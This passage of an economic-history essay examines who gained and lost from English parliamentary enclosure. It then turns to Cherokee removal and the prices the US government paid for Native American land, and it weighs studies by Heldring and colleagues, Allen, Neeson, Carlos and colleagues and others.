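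The surveyor mapped the land, and the commissioners held meetings where people could claim their rights. Claims had a deadline, and at Croydon they also had to be in writing, with an exact description of the claimant's tenure. A landowner with an attorney could do this easily, but a cottager who could not read, and who knew only that his father had kept a cow on the common, might have nothing to submit. When landowners eventually enclosed Sedgmoor, the commissioners allowed 1,798 of 4,063 claims. Some of the 2,265 they rejected were probably groundless, since the prospect of free land attracts weak claims, but nobody can now tell how many.

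An unsuccessful claimant could sometimes appeal to the Quarter Sessions (the county court of local magistrates) or to the Court of Chancery in London. In five of the enclosures that Hammond and Hammond examined, the commissioners' decision on claims was final, although at Wakefield an objector could make them take a barrister's opinion. In five others, the claimant could bring a lawsuit if he could pay for one. In most cases nobody could appeal against the plot they were given, for instance on the grounds that it was poor or far from their house.

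The commissioners ended their work with the award, a legal document and map that set out the new plots. They put it on the church door and had it read aloud. At Kingston Deverill in Wiltshire, they did this in August 1785, just over three years after their first meeting.

Hammond and Hammond thought that poor villagers were bound to lose under these rules. Most later historians find little corruption, and W. E. Tate, who studied the records closely, thought that the commissioners had if anything too much respect for legality. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because an honest commissioner who asked for proof would still turn down people whose rights rested on habit, and would turn down more of them if he followed the law more carefully.

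### Costs, tithes and Barton-upon-Humber

The owners had to pay for the lawyer, the survey, the commissioners, new roads and fences. Older historians put the cost at £2 or £3 an acre. Turner wrote in 1986 that it could reach £12 with fencing, but Heldring and colleagues cite a 1984 work of his for an average of at least £12 over the whole period. Even at £3 an acre, a farmer with 20 acres owed £60, more than his annual income of about £50. At £12 he owed £240. He had to pay when enclosure took place, before the new farm had earned him anything.

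Fencing was especially expensive per acre for small owners if each had to fence his own plot. A square plot of 5 acres needs about 124 yards of fence per acre, while a square plot of 100 acres needs about 28. Some Acts excused the tithe-owner from fencing his land, which left the other owners to pay for it.

Commissioners often gave the tithe-owner land in place of his tithes. Suppose that 20 acres produce crops worth £100 a year and cost £60 to farm. The tithe takes £10, which leaves the landowner £30. Without the tithe the land would bring in £40, or £2 an acre, so the tithe-owner's £10 is worth 5 acres. The landowner keeps 15 acres free of tithe, which bring in the same £30 as before. But he has lost a quarter of his land, and he may now have too little to keep a team of horses busy.

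Enclosure at Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire, in the 1790s, combined all of these changes. The parish had three open fields, meadows running down to the river Humber, a marsh, pastures for cows and horses, and a common on the hills. Afterwards all the common land was gone, and the parish had compact farms and new roads. The owners of the tithes, Marmaduke Nelson Graburn, William Graburn, and George and Sarah Uppleby, had pushed for the enclosure. These three families now owned 63 percent of the parish, including land they had received in exchange for tithes and other old dues. Without a figure for their holdings before enclosure, it is unclear how much they gained, but their share shows how a few owners could dominate a count by value.

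### Why the Acts came in two waves

Parliament passed 1,611 enclosure Acts before 1793, including 1,124 between 1755 and 1780, about 43 a year. Between 1793 and 1815, when Britain was at war with France for most of the time, it passed another 1,969, about 86 a year. According to Turner, landowners used the Acts of 1755–1780 and 1793–1815 to enclose 18 percent of England.

High grain prices fit the second wave much better than the first. Grain was cheap between 1725 and 1750, while demand for meat and dairy products was growing. Farmers on the heavy soils of the Midlands therefore wanted to turn ploughland into pasture, and they kept converting it after grain prices recovered. Most of the Acts of the 1760s and 1770s enclosed land of that kind. When grain prices rose steeply in the late 1790s, landowners enclosed lighter soils to grow more grain. They also ploughed up commons that had not been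 worth cultivating before, in counties such as Cumberland. Both waves of enclosure followed a rise in what the land could earn, from meat and dairy in the first and from grain in the second.

The cost of borrowing also mattered, because owners paid for enclosure at the start and recovered the money slowly. Suppose an owner let land for £1 an acre and could borrow at 5 percent. If enclosure cost £12 an acre, the rent would have had to rise by £0.60 a year just to cover the interest, and if it cost £3, by £0.15. The doubled rents that contemporaries expected would have covered the interest in either case. But Heldring and colleagues estimate from the rents of charity-owned land that enclosure raised rents by only about a quarter. In this example that is £0.25 an acre, which would have covered the interest if enclosure cost £3 an acre but fallen far short if it cost £12.

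Interest rates were unusually high during the French wars, but inflation was higher still, so borrowing was cheap in real terms. If a landowner borrowed at 5 percent while prices and rents rose by 7 percent a year, the debt shrank each year relative to the rent that would repay it.

Historians attribute much of enclosure to prices. Turner reports that economists have found a statistical link between price movements and the number of enclosures. Clark (1998), in *Commons Sense*, argues that enclosure was generally unprofitable until about 1750, when a change in relative prices made private plots slightly more efficient, and that owners then responded quickly to the modest profits. In his view, small owners' refusals had not delayed any large gains, because enclosure offered none.

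Robinson's explanation gives those refusals much more weight, and some evidence from places that enclosed late supports it. Parishes with many small owners tended to enclose later than parishes with few, although grain and meat prices were similar across a county. Prices may therefore explain in which decade owners wanted to enclose, and the number of small owners may explain which villages enclosed first.

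Parliament's rules could also have affected the timing of enclosure. Thompson points to work by the historian Julian Hoppit on new standing orders from 1781, which came just as the first wave ended. The role of population growth is harder to determine, because it raises demand for food, but better farming may also have helped cause it.

Counts of Acts also leave out enclosures that owners agreed among themselves. Turner thought such agreements were minor compared with Acts after 1750, but a later study of local records in four southern counties found that agreements were as common as Acts in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. The dates of agreements are poorly recorded. If many were made in the quiet years between the two waves, enclosure followed prices less closely than it appears to from the Acts alone.

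## What English commoners and small owners lost

Before enclosure, Thomas Whitfield, the lord of the manor at West Haddon in Northamptonshire, owned 262 acres and the right to the tithe. Afterwards he owned 600 acres, about a quarter of the parish, and the number of landowners had fallen by 18 percent. Heldring and colleagues cite these figures from the historian J. M. Neeson's *Commoners* (1993), along with similar cases from other counties, as evidence that enclosure made landholding more unequal.

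Neeson also used land tax records to trace owners across Northamptonshire. She found that small farms declined, large ones expanded, and land changed hands quickly. After enclosure, the owners with the least land were the most likely to drop out of the records. But the records don't show why an owner disappeared. He may have died, accepted a good price, or sold because he could not pay for his fences.

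The land tax does not identify the buyers either, but enclosure awards sometimes do. In a study of Warwickshire, J. M. Martin found land purchases in at least 55 of 133 awards, and in 34 awards the main landowner in the parish was adding to his estate. Other owners sold before the enclosure Act passed. At Little Brickhill in Buckinghamshire, the number of landowners fell sharply in the year before the Act, while George Henry Rose of Westminster was buying up land there. Turner thinks the sellers wanted to avoid the costs of enclosure. If so, these were forced sales, though a buyer who expected rents to rise could also afford to pay well. The number of sales does not show how much of the expected gain went to the sellers.

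Small owners also lost land to the owners of tithes. Commissioners gave tithe-owners 17.4 percent of the land they redistributed in Warwickshire and about 20 percent in Buckinghamshire. Turner thought this land was almost certainly worth more than the tithe it replaced. Since Whitfield owned the tithe at West Haddon, part of his gain probably came from this exchange rather than from buying out his neighbours.

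### Comparing enclosed parishes with the rest

A village can lose small owners for reasons unrelated to enclosure, so Heldring and colleagues compared thousands of parishes. They used the tithe surveys of 1836, which recorded wheat yields for 3,641 rural parishes, 1,163 of them enclosed by Parliament, and land values for 4,446 parishes. They calculated a Gini coefficient for each parish from the land values, counting tenants who owned no land as zeros.

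In a simple comparison, wheat yields were only about 3 percent higher in parishes enclosed by Act, and the Gini for landholdings was only 3 or 4 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100. But many of the parishes without an Act had already enclosed much of their land piece by piece. This may have raised their yields and made their holdings more unequal, which would hide the effect of an Act.

To get round this, Heldring and colleagues used the success of nearby petitions, which could make an Act more likely in a parish but should not otherwise have been connected with farming there. For each parish they calculated the share of petitions from the 350 nearest parishes that Parliament had passed. Neighbouring parishes would have faced many of the same MPs in committee, and some committees applied the standing orders more strictly than others. When Meldreth in Cambridgeshire petitioned in 1812, for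 example, both MPs for the county joined the committee, and an MP for neighbouring Hertfordshire reported on the Bill.

If Parliament passed 90 percent of the petitions around one parish and 70 percent of those around another, the estimates imply that the first parish is about 12 percentage points more likely to have an enclosure Act and has wheat yields about 5 percent higher. If the difference in yields comes entirely from the difference in the chance of enclosure, then enclosure raises yields by about 45 percent (0.052 / 0.116), which is the study's main result. The same method gives a rise of 22 points in the Gini, compared with an average of 74.

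The yield estimate has a standard error of 19 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 82 percent. The study has also not been published in a journal. Heldring and colleagues first circulated it in 2022 and revised it in 2024, and the NBER still listed it as a working paper in August 2026.

Even if the 45 percent is correct, it applies only to parishes whose decision depended on their chances in Parliament. Parishes that would never have petitioned, because earlier enclosure had left them little to gain, do not affect the estimate. To estimate the effect on an average parish, Heldring and colleagues ranked parishes by how reluctant they would have been to use an Act, estimated the gain at each level, and averaged the results. Yields with an Act were much the same at every level, but yields without one were higher in the more reluctant parishes, so the gain fell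 from large in the keenest parishes to small in the most reluctant.

According to their introduction, the average effect is 75 to 78 percent below the main estimate, which would make it about 11 percent for yields. The appendix instead defines these percentages as shares of the gap between the main estimate and the simple comparison. For yields, the main estimate is 45 percent and the simple comparison is 3 percent, so removing 75 percent of the gap gives an average effect of about 14 percent. The 78 percent is for inequality, where the average effect is 5 to 8 points instead of 22. Both averages rely partly on extrapolation, because few of the most reluctant parishes had an Act.

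The method fails if anything else connects the success of nearby petitions with a parish's farming. For instance, districts with many independent small farmers might have defeated more Bills and also farmed differently. Heldring and colleagues checked for this and found no link between the success of petitions and the share of yeomen (prosperous farmers) in wills from around 1700, tax payments in 1525 or the soil's suitability for wheat. When they left out each parish's nearest neighbours, the result held until they had removed about 100, then fell towards zero. It would fall if more distant parishes had faced different committees, but also if the method was detecting similarities between neighbouring districts. Summerhill, in *Comment on Heldring, Robinson, and Vollmer (HRV)*, warns that such similarities can also make the margin of error look smaller than it is.

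The yield data also have gaps. The surveyors usually recorded no yields where enclosure had already replaced the tithe with land. Where it had replaced only part of the tithe, they rarely covered the newly enclosed land, so some figures may describe fields that the Act did not affect. Heldring and colleagues got similar results when they dropped the parishes that had given up their tithes, and again when they dropped the Midland counties, where most of the missing parishes lie.

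### More output or higher rents

Estimates of how much enclosure raised wheat yields differ greatly, mainly because historians have compared different things.

| Estimate | What it compares | Rise in wheat yields |
|---|---|---|
| Allen's later work (1992) | Enclosed and open parishes | 1.9% |
| Heldring and colleagues, simple comparison | Parishes with and without an Act | 3% |
| Heldring and colleagues, average effect | All types of parish, after allowing for earlier enclosure | 11–14% |
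| Turner | Several earlier studies | About 25% |
| Heldring and colleagues, main estimate | Parishes that depended on their chances in Parliament | 45% |
| Arthur Young (1808) | Two neighbouring villages | 50% |

Young compared Childersley, which was enclosed, with Hardwicke, which was still open. According to slides by Heldring and colleagues, he judged the soil to be "perfectly similar". But he strongly favoured enclosure, and two villages cannot represent England. Summerhill suggests that both sides may be right about different places. He concludes that enclosure had little or no effect on yields in the Midlands, but adds that "the Midlands are not England".

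Rents are another way to measure the gain. Suppose a farm sells £100 of produce a year and pays £30 in rent and £70 for labour, seed and animals. If its rent doubles after enclosure and its other costs stay the same, it must sell £130 of produce to break even, which is 30 percent more from the same resources. McCloskey later used this method to estimate that enclosure raised productivity by about 30 percent, although she thought the figure could be as low as 6.5 percent.

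Heldring and colleagues found that rents on charity-owned land rose by about a quarter after enclosure. They followed 4,347 plots over time and compared those enclosed by an Act with those that were not. The two groups' rents moved together before enclosure and diverged in the decade when it took place. Since rent was about 30 percent of costs, they calculate in the same way that productivity rose by only 7.5 percent. They prefer their yield estimate because it includes changes in farming after enclosure, such as more turnips and better crop rotations.

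The calculation depends on open-field rents having matched what the land was worth. Suppose the farmer had instead paid £30 in rent and £40 in other costs, and kept £30. After enclosure, the landlord could double the rent even if the farm still sold only £100 of produce. That would move £30 from the farmer to the landlord without adding to output.

This is how Allen read the evidence from the 231 farms Young described. He also suggested two reasons why open-field rents had stayed low. Some tenants had long leases at customary rents, and in open fields the tenants chose the crops, so a landlord who wanted them to adopt new methods had to let them keep some of the benefit. Tenants lost both protections at enclosure, because almost every enclosure Act cancelled existing leases and enclosure ended the village's control over cropping.

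Allen's explanation also weakens a common argument for large gains in output. McCloskey reasoned that if an enclosure was profitable, it must have raised output by at least enough to cover its cost, and Heldring and colleagues make a similar point about yields. But owners needed only higher rents to profit, and a doubled rent would have covered the interest on the cost even if output had not risen.

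The weak point in Allen's case is that rent per acre was slightly lower on the enclosed farms in his sample than on the open ones, £0.65 against £0.73. He inferred from what open-field farmers had left over that their rents could double, but he did not observe this. The comparison is also difficult because open-field farmers had more common pasture, which their acreage did not include. Once he allowed for this and for differences in climate, the two kinds of farm were about equally efficient. Critics have also doubted Young's choice of farms, since he arranged much of one tour with landlords he met at the York races. Allen replied that Young would, if anything, have looked for efficient enclosed farms, which would have biased the results in favour of enclosure.

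If Allen is right, the people who lost most of this income were not poor. His open-field farms averaged 247 acres. At £0.73 an acre, a doubled rent would have cost such a farmer about £180 a year. These farmers were weak holders only compared with their landlords, who could get Parliament to cancel their leases without asking them.

### Who had a common right to lose

Landless villagers do not appear in any of these estimates, because the tithe surveys listed only people who owned or farmed land. The economic historian Jane Humphries argued in 1990 that labouring families had depended heavily on the commons for milk, fuel and food. Women and children did most of the work on the commons, so enclosure took away their contribution to the household and made families more dependent on men's wages. Humphries relied largely on eighteenth-century writers' accounts of what a cow or a supply of fuel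 was worth to a family. Such accounts can show how much a family with a cow on the common lost, but not how many families had one.

Shaw-Taylor found that most labourers had no common right, partly by counting pasture rights in ten villages in the south and east Midlands (*Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat*, 2002). If these villages were typical, enclosure can't have turned a large class of cow-keeping labourers into wage workers. But ten villages in one region are a small sample, and commons were much larger in places such as the northern hills.

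Neeson agreed with Shaw-Taylor about who held legal common rights, but she distinguished these rights from a wider range of customary uses, such as gathering fuel, which many more villagers enjoyed and which commissioners sometimes ignored. A labourer who had no pasture rights by Shaw-Taylor's count could therefore still heat a cottage with furze from the common. Fuel gathering left few records and is harder to count than pasture rights, so historians may underestimate how many people did it.

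Allen estimated that farmers would pay about 6 shillings a year for the right to graze one sheep on the common, and Young's figures for the profit on such a sheep were nearly the same. The right to graze two or three sheep was therefore worth about as much as the rent of an acre of open field. Farmers would not have paid for worthless pasture, so overgrazing had not ruined the commons.

When commissioners compensated cottagers, they often gave them very little land. At Burton Latimer in Northamptonshire, the cottagers and householders received about 73 acres in place of the 800 acres of upland they had used. An acre of private land was worth more than an acre of shared pasture, and local farmers may have used the same upland, so the cottagers could have lost less than nine-tenths of the land's value. Young found that allotments for people without a legal right were rarely larger than an acre,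 which was too little to feed a cow. An enclosure commissioner told him that in such cases "both cow and land are sold to the opulent farmer".

Some people received nothing. At Barton-upon-Humber the commissioners rejected between 12 and 15 percent of claims, far fewer than at Sedgmoor. People there also lost the right to gather furze and cut turf, typically without compensation. At Croston in Lancashire, the two families who were lords of the manor shared the common with people who had rights to use it. The lords received almost 600 of its 800 acres, and the number of farmers there with less than 5 acres fell from 68 to 40.

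### Where people went

Karl Marx argued that enclosure drove country people into the new factories. Heldring and colleagues tested this with the 1851 census, which recorded people's homes and birthplaces. For each parish, they calculated the share of people who had left who lived in the industrial counties of the north. Parishes with an enclosure Act were 3 percentage points more likely to be among those with the highest shares, compared with an average of 5 percent. They think this is mainly because enclosure was more common in the Midlands and the north, and most people did not move far. Migrants from enclosed parishes were no more likely than others to work in manufacturing.

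The study also describes out-migration as higher from enclosed parishes, but these figures show only where migrants went, not how many left. An older study by N. F. R. Crafts offers better evidence on numbers. It compared counties and found a small link between enclosure and out-migration. This link does not show that anyone was forced to leave, since a young labourer might have moved to Manchester for higher wages whether or not his village still had a common.

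### The charge of robbery

Marx called Parliamentary enclosure a form of robbery in which landowners used the law to give themselves the people's land. Hammond and Hammond largely agreed, and thought their argument held whether or not enclosure raised output. In 1963 the historian E. P. Thompson (not the Thompson who counted failed enclosure Bills) described it as "a plain enough case of class robbery". Heldring and colleagues object to words like "robbery" because Tate and others found that the commissioners mostly kept to the law.

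This objection doesn't answer E. P. Thompson. He had written in the same sentence that the robbery followed fair rules of property and law laid down by property owners, so he would expect commissioners to have followed those rules scrupulously. To judge his charge, historians have to ask what the rules themselves did to each group.

Small landowners have a weaker claim to have been robbed than the other losers. McCloskey points out that an authority with no regard for fairness could have enclosed a village overnight by giving all the land to one person, and that enclosure was expensive because the law protected the other owners. Small owners were expropriated but received private plots as compensation, though they might have to pay for an enclosure they had opposed. The compensation was worth less to owners who had to sell their plots to cover that cost.

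Tenant farmers lost their leases and got no land in return. But a landlord could have raised the rent when a lease ran out, so the Act mainly took away the remaining years of the lease and the tenants' control over the crops. If Allen is right about how much rents changed, this still transferred a large amount of income from tenants to landlords without the tenants' consent.

The word "robbery" fits best where people had used a common for generations without a legal right to it, and lost that use without payment. Labourers in Shaw-Taylor's villages who had no cow on the common could have been robbed only of the fuel and other things they gathered there, or of pasture rights lost before Parliament became involved.

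## Cherokee removal and the price of Native American land

The Cherokee could defend their land in ways that English cottagers could not. They had an elected government, treaties with the United States and, from 1832, a Supreme Court ruling that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory, but the US Army still marched them west in 1838.

### From treaties to removal

In 1763 the British government claimed the sole right to buy Native American land. Congress did the same in 1790, making any purchase void unless the tribe had agreed to it in a public treaty with the federal government. This protected tribes from swindlers but left them with only one lawful buyer. At first the federal government could not easily coerce them. Carlos, Feir and Redish (2022), in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, explain that it had little money and no standing army, and saw the tribes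 as possible allies of its European rivals. By 1790 it had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it.

The Cherokee sold land in several treaties and kept a territory that covered parts of Georgia, Alabama, Tennessee and North Carolina. Federal officials urged them to farm like their white neighbours, and many did. They produced more food than they needed, and a rich minority ran plantations with enslaved workers. In the 1820s they adopted a written constitution and a two-house legislature.

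In 1802 Georgia gave up its claims to land further west, and in return the federal government promised to buy out the tribes inside the state at federal expense, once it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. Once the Cherokee had farms, schools and a constitution, they looked unlikely ever to sell. According to *Cherokee Removal*, the prospect that they would stay for good made white settlers and their leaders more determined to remove them.

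Cotton planters were spreading across Georgia and Alabama towards Cherokee country. In December 1828 the Georgia legislature voted to extend state law over the Cherokee land within its borders. The first newspaper report of gold there appeared on 1 August 1829, according to America's Best History's *History Timeline 1830s*, and miners poured in.

In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which allowed the president to offer tribes land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their land in the existing states, and provided money to move them. The Act did not authorise him to force anyone to go. Missionaries and leading Whig politicians opposed the Act, as Teaching American History's *Indian Removal* describes. Georgia then had the Cherokee land surveyed and divided into lots, which it gave to white Georgians by lottery from 1832. Ordinary lots were 160 acres, and lots in the gold district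 were 40 acres. In 1835 the principal chief, John Ross, came home to find a lottery winner living in his house.

That December a small group led by Major Ridge signed the Treaty of New Echota without Ross's authority. It ceded all the Cherokee land in the east, 7,882,240 acres, for $5 million and land in the west. The Senate ratified it by a single vote, according to the Georgia Historical Society's *Record of Spoliations, Volume 1, 1836-1838*. That volume, the first of three, contains 423 Cherokee claims for stolen property. In 1838 soldiers held the remaining Cherokee in stockades and then sent them to what is now Oklahoma. The usual estimate is that 4,000 people died because of the removal, but *The price of Cherokee removal* (Gregg and Wishart, 2012) puts the number considerably lower.

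### Why the court ruling did not save the land

The Supreme Court under Chief Justice John Marshall had already weakened the Cherokee position. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) it held that tribes had a legal right to occupy their land but could not sell it to whomever they pleased. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831) it declined to block Georgia's laws because it considered the Cherokee a "domestic dependent nation" that could not sue a state as a foreign country could.

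A year later the Cherokee won through the case of Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom Georgia had imprisoned for living in Cherokee country without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia* the Court held that the state's laws did not apply there, so Worcester should go free. Georgia kept him in prison until the following year.

The ruling settled a prisoner's case and did not order anyone to expel the miners or stop the lottery. Doing either would have taken soldiers or marshals, who answered to President Andrew Jackson, and he wanted the Cherokee to leave. His administration refused to interfere with Georgia, as a Cherokee writer recalls in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Cherokee families could not easily defend themselves in the local courts, because Georgia did not let them testify against white people.

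*Worcester* also protected the land only against Georgia. The federal government could still acquire it by treaty, and the president and Senate decided which Cherokee they would accept as signatories. The Treaty of New Echota, signed by a few Cherokee and ratified by the Senate, ended the title that the Supreme Court had upheld three years earlier. Carlos and colleagues regard the treaty as invalid under both Cherokee and US law, but no court set it aside.

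Ridge's group thought the Cherokee would lose the land whatever they did and should at least be paid for it. That makes the treaty a forced sale even for those who signed it willingly, and most Cherokee did not accept it at all. *The Cherokee Nation of Indians* records that the division continued in the west, with feuds and political murders among the Cherokee parties before a new treaty in 1846.

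### Gold, cotton and the other explanations

Gold probably made Cherokee removal faster and more violent, since it brought in thousands of intruders, but it did not start the campaign. Georgia had wanted the Cherokee out since at least 1802, and it extended its laws over them eight months before the first newspaper report of gold. The Georgia Historical Society nevertheless attributes the Removal Act to the discovery of gold. Teaching American History dates the discovery to 1828, while Carlos and colleagues date it to the early 1830s.

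Demand for cotton land is harder to rule out as a cause of removal. Planters had been moving towards Cherokee land for thirty years, so this explanation would fit Georgia acting at any time in the 1820s. Cotton prices are little help in testing it, because they were low in 1828, when Georgia acted, and much higher in 1835, when Ridge signed. Planters could have wanted the land even when prices were low because they expected them to rise.

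*Cherokee Removal* traces Georgia's claim on Cherokee land to the 1780s, when politicians drew state boundaries through Cherokee territory as if nobody lived there. That claim explains why Georgians felt entitled to the land, but not why they waited until 1828 to enforce it. Rising land value could explain the timing, and so could the constitution that the Cherokee adopted in 1827, which declared them a sovereign nation on land that Georgia considered its own. The two came too close together for their dates to show how much each contributed.

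Racial ideology took more than one form. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), a lawyer told the Supreme Court that Native Americans merely hunted over their land and did not own it as white people did. Pressure on the Cherokee grew as they became farmers, though it should have eased if that had been the real objection. Georgia's lottery fits a simpler belief, that good land should belong to white people, which would have applied however the Cherokee lived.

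Michigan is a useful comparison because the same government wanted to remove tribes there, and its officials presumably held similar views on race. In 1838 most of the Native American communities refused to go, and only 651 people moved west out of a population of between 7,600 and 8,300. By 1850 about 6,000 lived on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales with money from earlier treaties. Carlos and colleagues think these communities resisted more successfully than the Cherokee "probably" because fewer settlers wanted to live there, given the poorer land and harsher climate. This fits the claim that weak holders lose land when it becomes valuable. But those who bought plots also gained title that their white neighbours recognised, which could have protected them even if more settlers had come.

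Washington's failure to police settlers was more a part of how rising land values led to Cherokee land loss than a separate cause. The army had had the power since 1807 to expel people who settled illegally on tribal or federal land, but it rarely did so. In 1830 federal troops drove miners out of Cherokee country until Jackson withdrew them at the request of Georgia's governor, so the government was able to police the border and chose not to. Squatters gained political influence as their numbers grew, and in the same year Congress began giving them the first right to buy the public land they had occupied, up to 160 acres at the minimum price. Poor policing would be a separate cause if settlers had also overrun land that was worth little.

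### What the government paid for land

In 1840 the Senate asked for a list of every purchase of Native American land since the founding of the federal government. Van Buren's *Message from the President of the United States* supplied a list compiled by the Office of Indian Affairs. It covers 442,866,370 acres, for which the government calculated it had given $85,088,803, or about 19 cents an acre.

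Most of that, about $53.8 million, was land that the government gave or reserved to the tribes, usually valued at $1.25 an acre, the minimum price settlers paid for public land. Some tribes later had to give up the land they had received. The money and goods came to $31.3 million, or 7 cents an acre.

The table gives some examples, leaving out the value of any land that the tribes received.

| Year | Sellers | Acres (millions) | Money and goods | Cents per acre |
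|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1795 | Wyandot, Delaware and others | 11.8 | $210,000 | 1.8 |
| 1806 | Cherokee | 1.2 | $44,000 | 3.6 |
| 1808 | Osage | 50.3 | $60,000 | 0.1 |
| 1814 | Creek | 14.3 | $120,000 | 0.8 |
| 1816 | Cherokee | 1.4 | $65,000 | 4.7 |
| 1833 | Chickasaw | 6.4 | $3,046,000 | 47 |
| 1834 | Seminole | 4.0 | $295,500 | 7.3 |
| 1836 | Ottawa and Chippewa | 13.7 | $2,309,451 | 17 |
| 1836 | Cherokee (New Echota) | 7.9 | $6,224,279 | 79 |

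These figures are rough. The office had only a few months to prepare them, some treaties promised unspecified amounts of goods, and the Chickasaw figure is mostly an estimate of what their land would fetch when the government sold it on their behalf. The list also records what the government calculated it owed, which may differ from what the tribes received.

The New Echota price was among the highest in the list, but it was still low. The office valued most of the land it gave in exchange at $1.25 an acre, and at that rate the Cherokee land would have been worth $9.85 million. The office valued the whole payment, including the western land the Cherokee received, at only $6.72 million. However, nobody would have paid $1.25 an acre for the whole territory at once, because much of it was mountain and buyers of public land paid that price for surveyed plots of their choice.

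The Cherokee did not receive the whole sum either, because part of it went toward the cost of their own removal. *Treaty with the Cherokee, 1835* required the United States to pay for removal. But the treaty of 1846 set a total of $6,647,067 and let the government deduct what it had spent on moving and feeding the Cherokee, and on their farm buildings, ferries and debts, before distributing the rest.

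Gregg and Wishart estimated the full cost of removal at about $9.24 million in 1838 dollars, according to the blog post *March of Tears* (2018). Their abstract puts the taxpayers' share at roughly 44 percent, which leaves about $5.2 million for the Cherokee. Relative to a year's income, that was more than any major war has cost the American population. The largest part of the Cherokee loss was the value of land the government had not paid for, followed by lost farm output and then deaths. This order depends on the dollar value the economists assigned to a life, but the Cherokee would have been poorer at any value, so their share of the gain was negative.

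The Georgia lottery winners, who gained most from the removal, got their plots for a small fee, while the federal government paid for the treaty and sent the army. In the raid-or-trade model, a settler has more reason to take land by force when others pay for the fighting. In this case the federal government paid for the purchase too.

### Did military strength lower the price?

In his master's thesis, *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) set out a theory of how force affects a negotiated price and tested it on treaties with Native Americans. He concluded that the government had used its superior military strength to pay less for their land. The thesis is not independent support for the raid-or-trade model, because Terry Anderson, one of the two economists behind the model, chaired the thesis committee.

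The prices in Van Buren's list partly support his claim. The Creeks, who had just lost a war against the United States, received less than a cent an acre in 1814. Two years later their Cherokee neighbours, who had fought on the American side, received more than five times as much per acre. But the Osage, whom the United States had not defeated, received even less per acre than the Creeks for a huge area far from most settlers.

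In 1836 the Cherokee got 79 cents an acre and the Ottawa and Chippewa got 17. Neither group could have held off the army for long, so the price evidently depended on the value of the land as well as on force. Politics may also have mattered, because the Cherokee treaty passed by one vote and might have failed on less generous terms. The Cherokee could make removal politically awkward through lawyers, petitions and northern sympathisers.

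Carlos and colleagues look for two signs of falling bargaining power, but do not discuss prices. The first sign is the timing of transfers. For each present-day county, they found the year between 1790 and 1871 in which a tribe first ceded land there, and compared it with the number of settlers in that county and its neighbours. Even a few settlers in a neighbouring county made a transfer more likely in the following decade. But settlers also moved towards land that they expected the government to open soon, which may explain part of this pattern.

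Carlos and colleagues also use work by the political scientist Arthur Spirling, who scored the wording of 595 treaties and other land agreements from 1784 to 1911. Words such as "peace" and "friendship" counted as conciliatory, and words such as "relinquish" as harsh. The wording became harsher over the nineteenth century. Carlos and colleagues point out that growing demand for land could have strengthened the tribes' position if their rights had been secure, and they take Spirling's result as evidence that it did not. But wording is an indirect measure of terms. Payments per acre in Van Buren's list rose steeply in the 1830s, so a tribe could still be paid more per acre under a harshly worded treaty than under a friendly one from 1800.

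### What the counts of treaties and battles leave out

Some summaries of Anderson and McChesney's counts place the shift from treaties to battles around 1830. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reproduces a newspaper summary that places it at 1840, with far more treaties than battles in every decade before then. According to the same summary, battles increased sharply after the Civil War and treaties stopped.

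Cherokee removal is a problem for counting treaties and battles, because the army carried it out, yet it adds one treaty to the count and no battles. So a decade with many treaties and few battles may have been peaceful only because the landholders could see that fighting was hopeless.

In 1871 Congress ended treaty-making with the tribes by adding one line to a spending bill, partly because the House of Representatives resented having to pay for treaties that only the Senate could approve. The government went on acquiring land by statute and presidential order, which a count of treaties leaves out.

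Some signed treaties never took effect. In 1851 more than 100 tribes in California signed 18 treaties, agreeing to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the tribes lost all of the land without compensation. Senator Weller of California explained that the reservations contained mineral land, and that once it was worth mining "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders".

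The number of battles also depends on the definition. Carlos and colleagues cite a historical atlas that lists 160 major battles and a recent study of army records that found over 1,800 violent incidents between 1830 and 1897. Because these counts differ about tenfold, the long-term trend is more reliable than the exact decade in which battles overtook treaties.

### The later cost of broken treaties

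In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that a war with Native Americans, fought for the sake of a few intruders, would cost other Americans "a thousand times their value in taxes". He thought it cheaper and more just to send soldiers against the intruders. His figure was rhetorical, but he was right that taxpayers would pay for such a war.

Nobody seems to have calculated the total. An old tally on Access Genealogy counts more than 40 wars between the United States and Native Americans, in which about 19,000 white people died. It also counts over 5,000 white people and 8,500 Native Americans killed since 1775 in small fights outside those wars. A nineteenth-century campaigner against the government's policy claimed that ten white people had died in the wars for every Native American. These figures cannot both describe the same kind of fighting, and neither comes with a method that a historian could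 check.

A larger difficulty is deciding which wars resulted from broken treaties. The Seminoles fought the United States from 1835 to 1842, after it tried to move them west under a treaty that many of them rejected. The 7 cents an acre in Van Buren's list does not include the cost of that war. On the northern Plains, the government reduced the Great Sioux reservation after miners found minerals there. These are strong cases, but settlers and tribes also fought where no treaty existed. Measuring how much broken treaties contributed to war would require comparing places where the government kept its treaties with places where it broke them, and it kept too few to make that comparison possible.

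Army spending gives a rough upper limit. After the Civil War the United States kept about 25,000 soldiers, a third of them in the military division that covered the Plains. Some of these soldiers would have been there even if the government had honoured every treaty.

Spirling's scores suggest that broken promises did not make later land more expensive, although a tribe that had seen one treaty fail had reason to ask for more money in advance or refuse to sign. The government repeatedly returned for more land, up to five times in the same county, and the language of the agreements became harsher each time power shifted further in its favour. Tribes could not sell to anyone else, so distrust gave them little leverage. But the agreements leave out tribes that refused to sign, who might have faced a war or a presidential order instead.

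Tribes sometimes won rulings much later that the government had paid too little for their land. Under the Treaty of New Echota, the Cherokee were to keep their western land permanently. Around 1890 a federal commission tried to buy some of it. The Cherokee were earning $200,000 a year by leasing it to cattle ranchers, which gave them a good reason to refuse, so the commission had the cattle removed. The Cherokee then sold for $1.29 an acre. In the twentieth century the Indian Claims Commission, which Congress had set up to hear tribes' complaints, ruled that the government should have paid $3.75 an acre.

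## Māori and Native American land after individual titles

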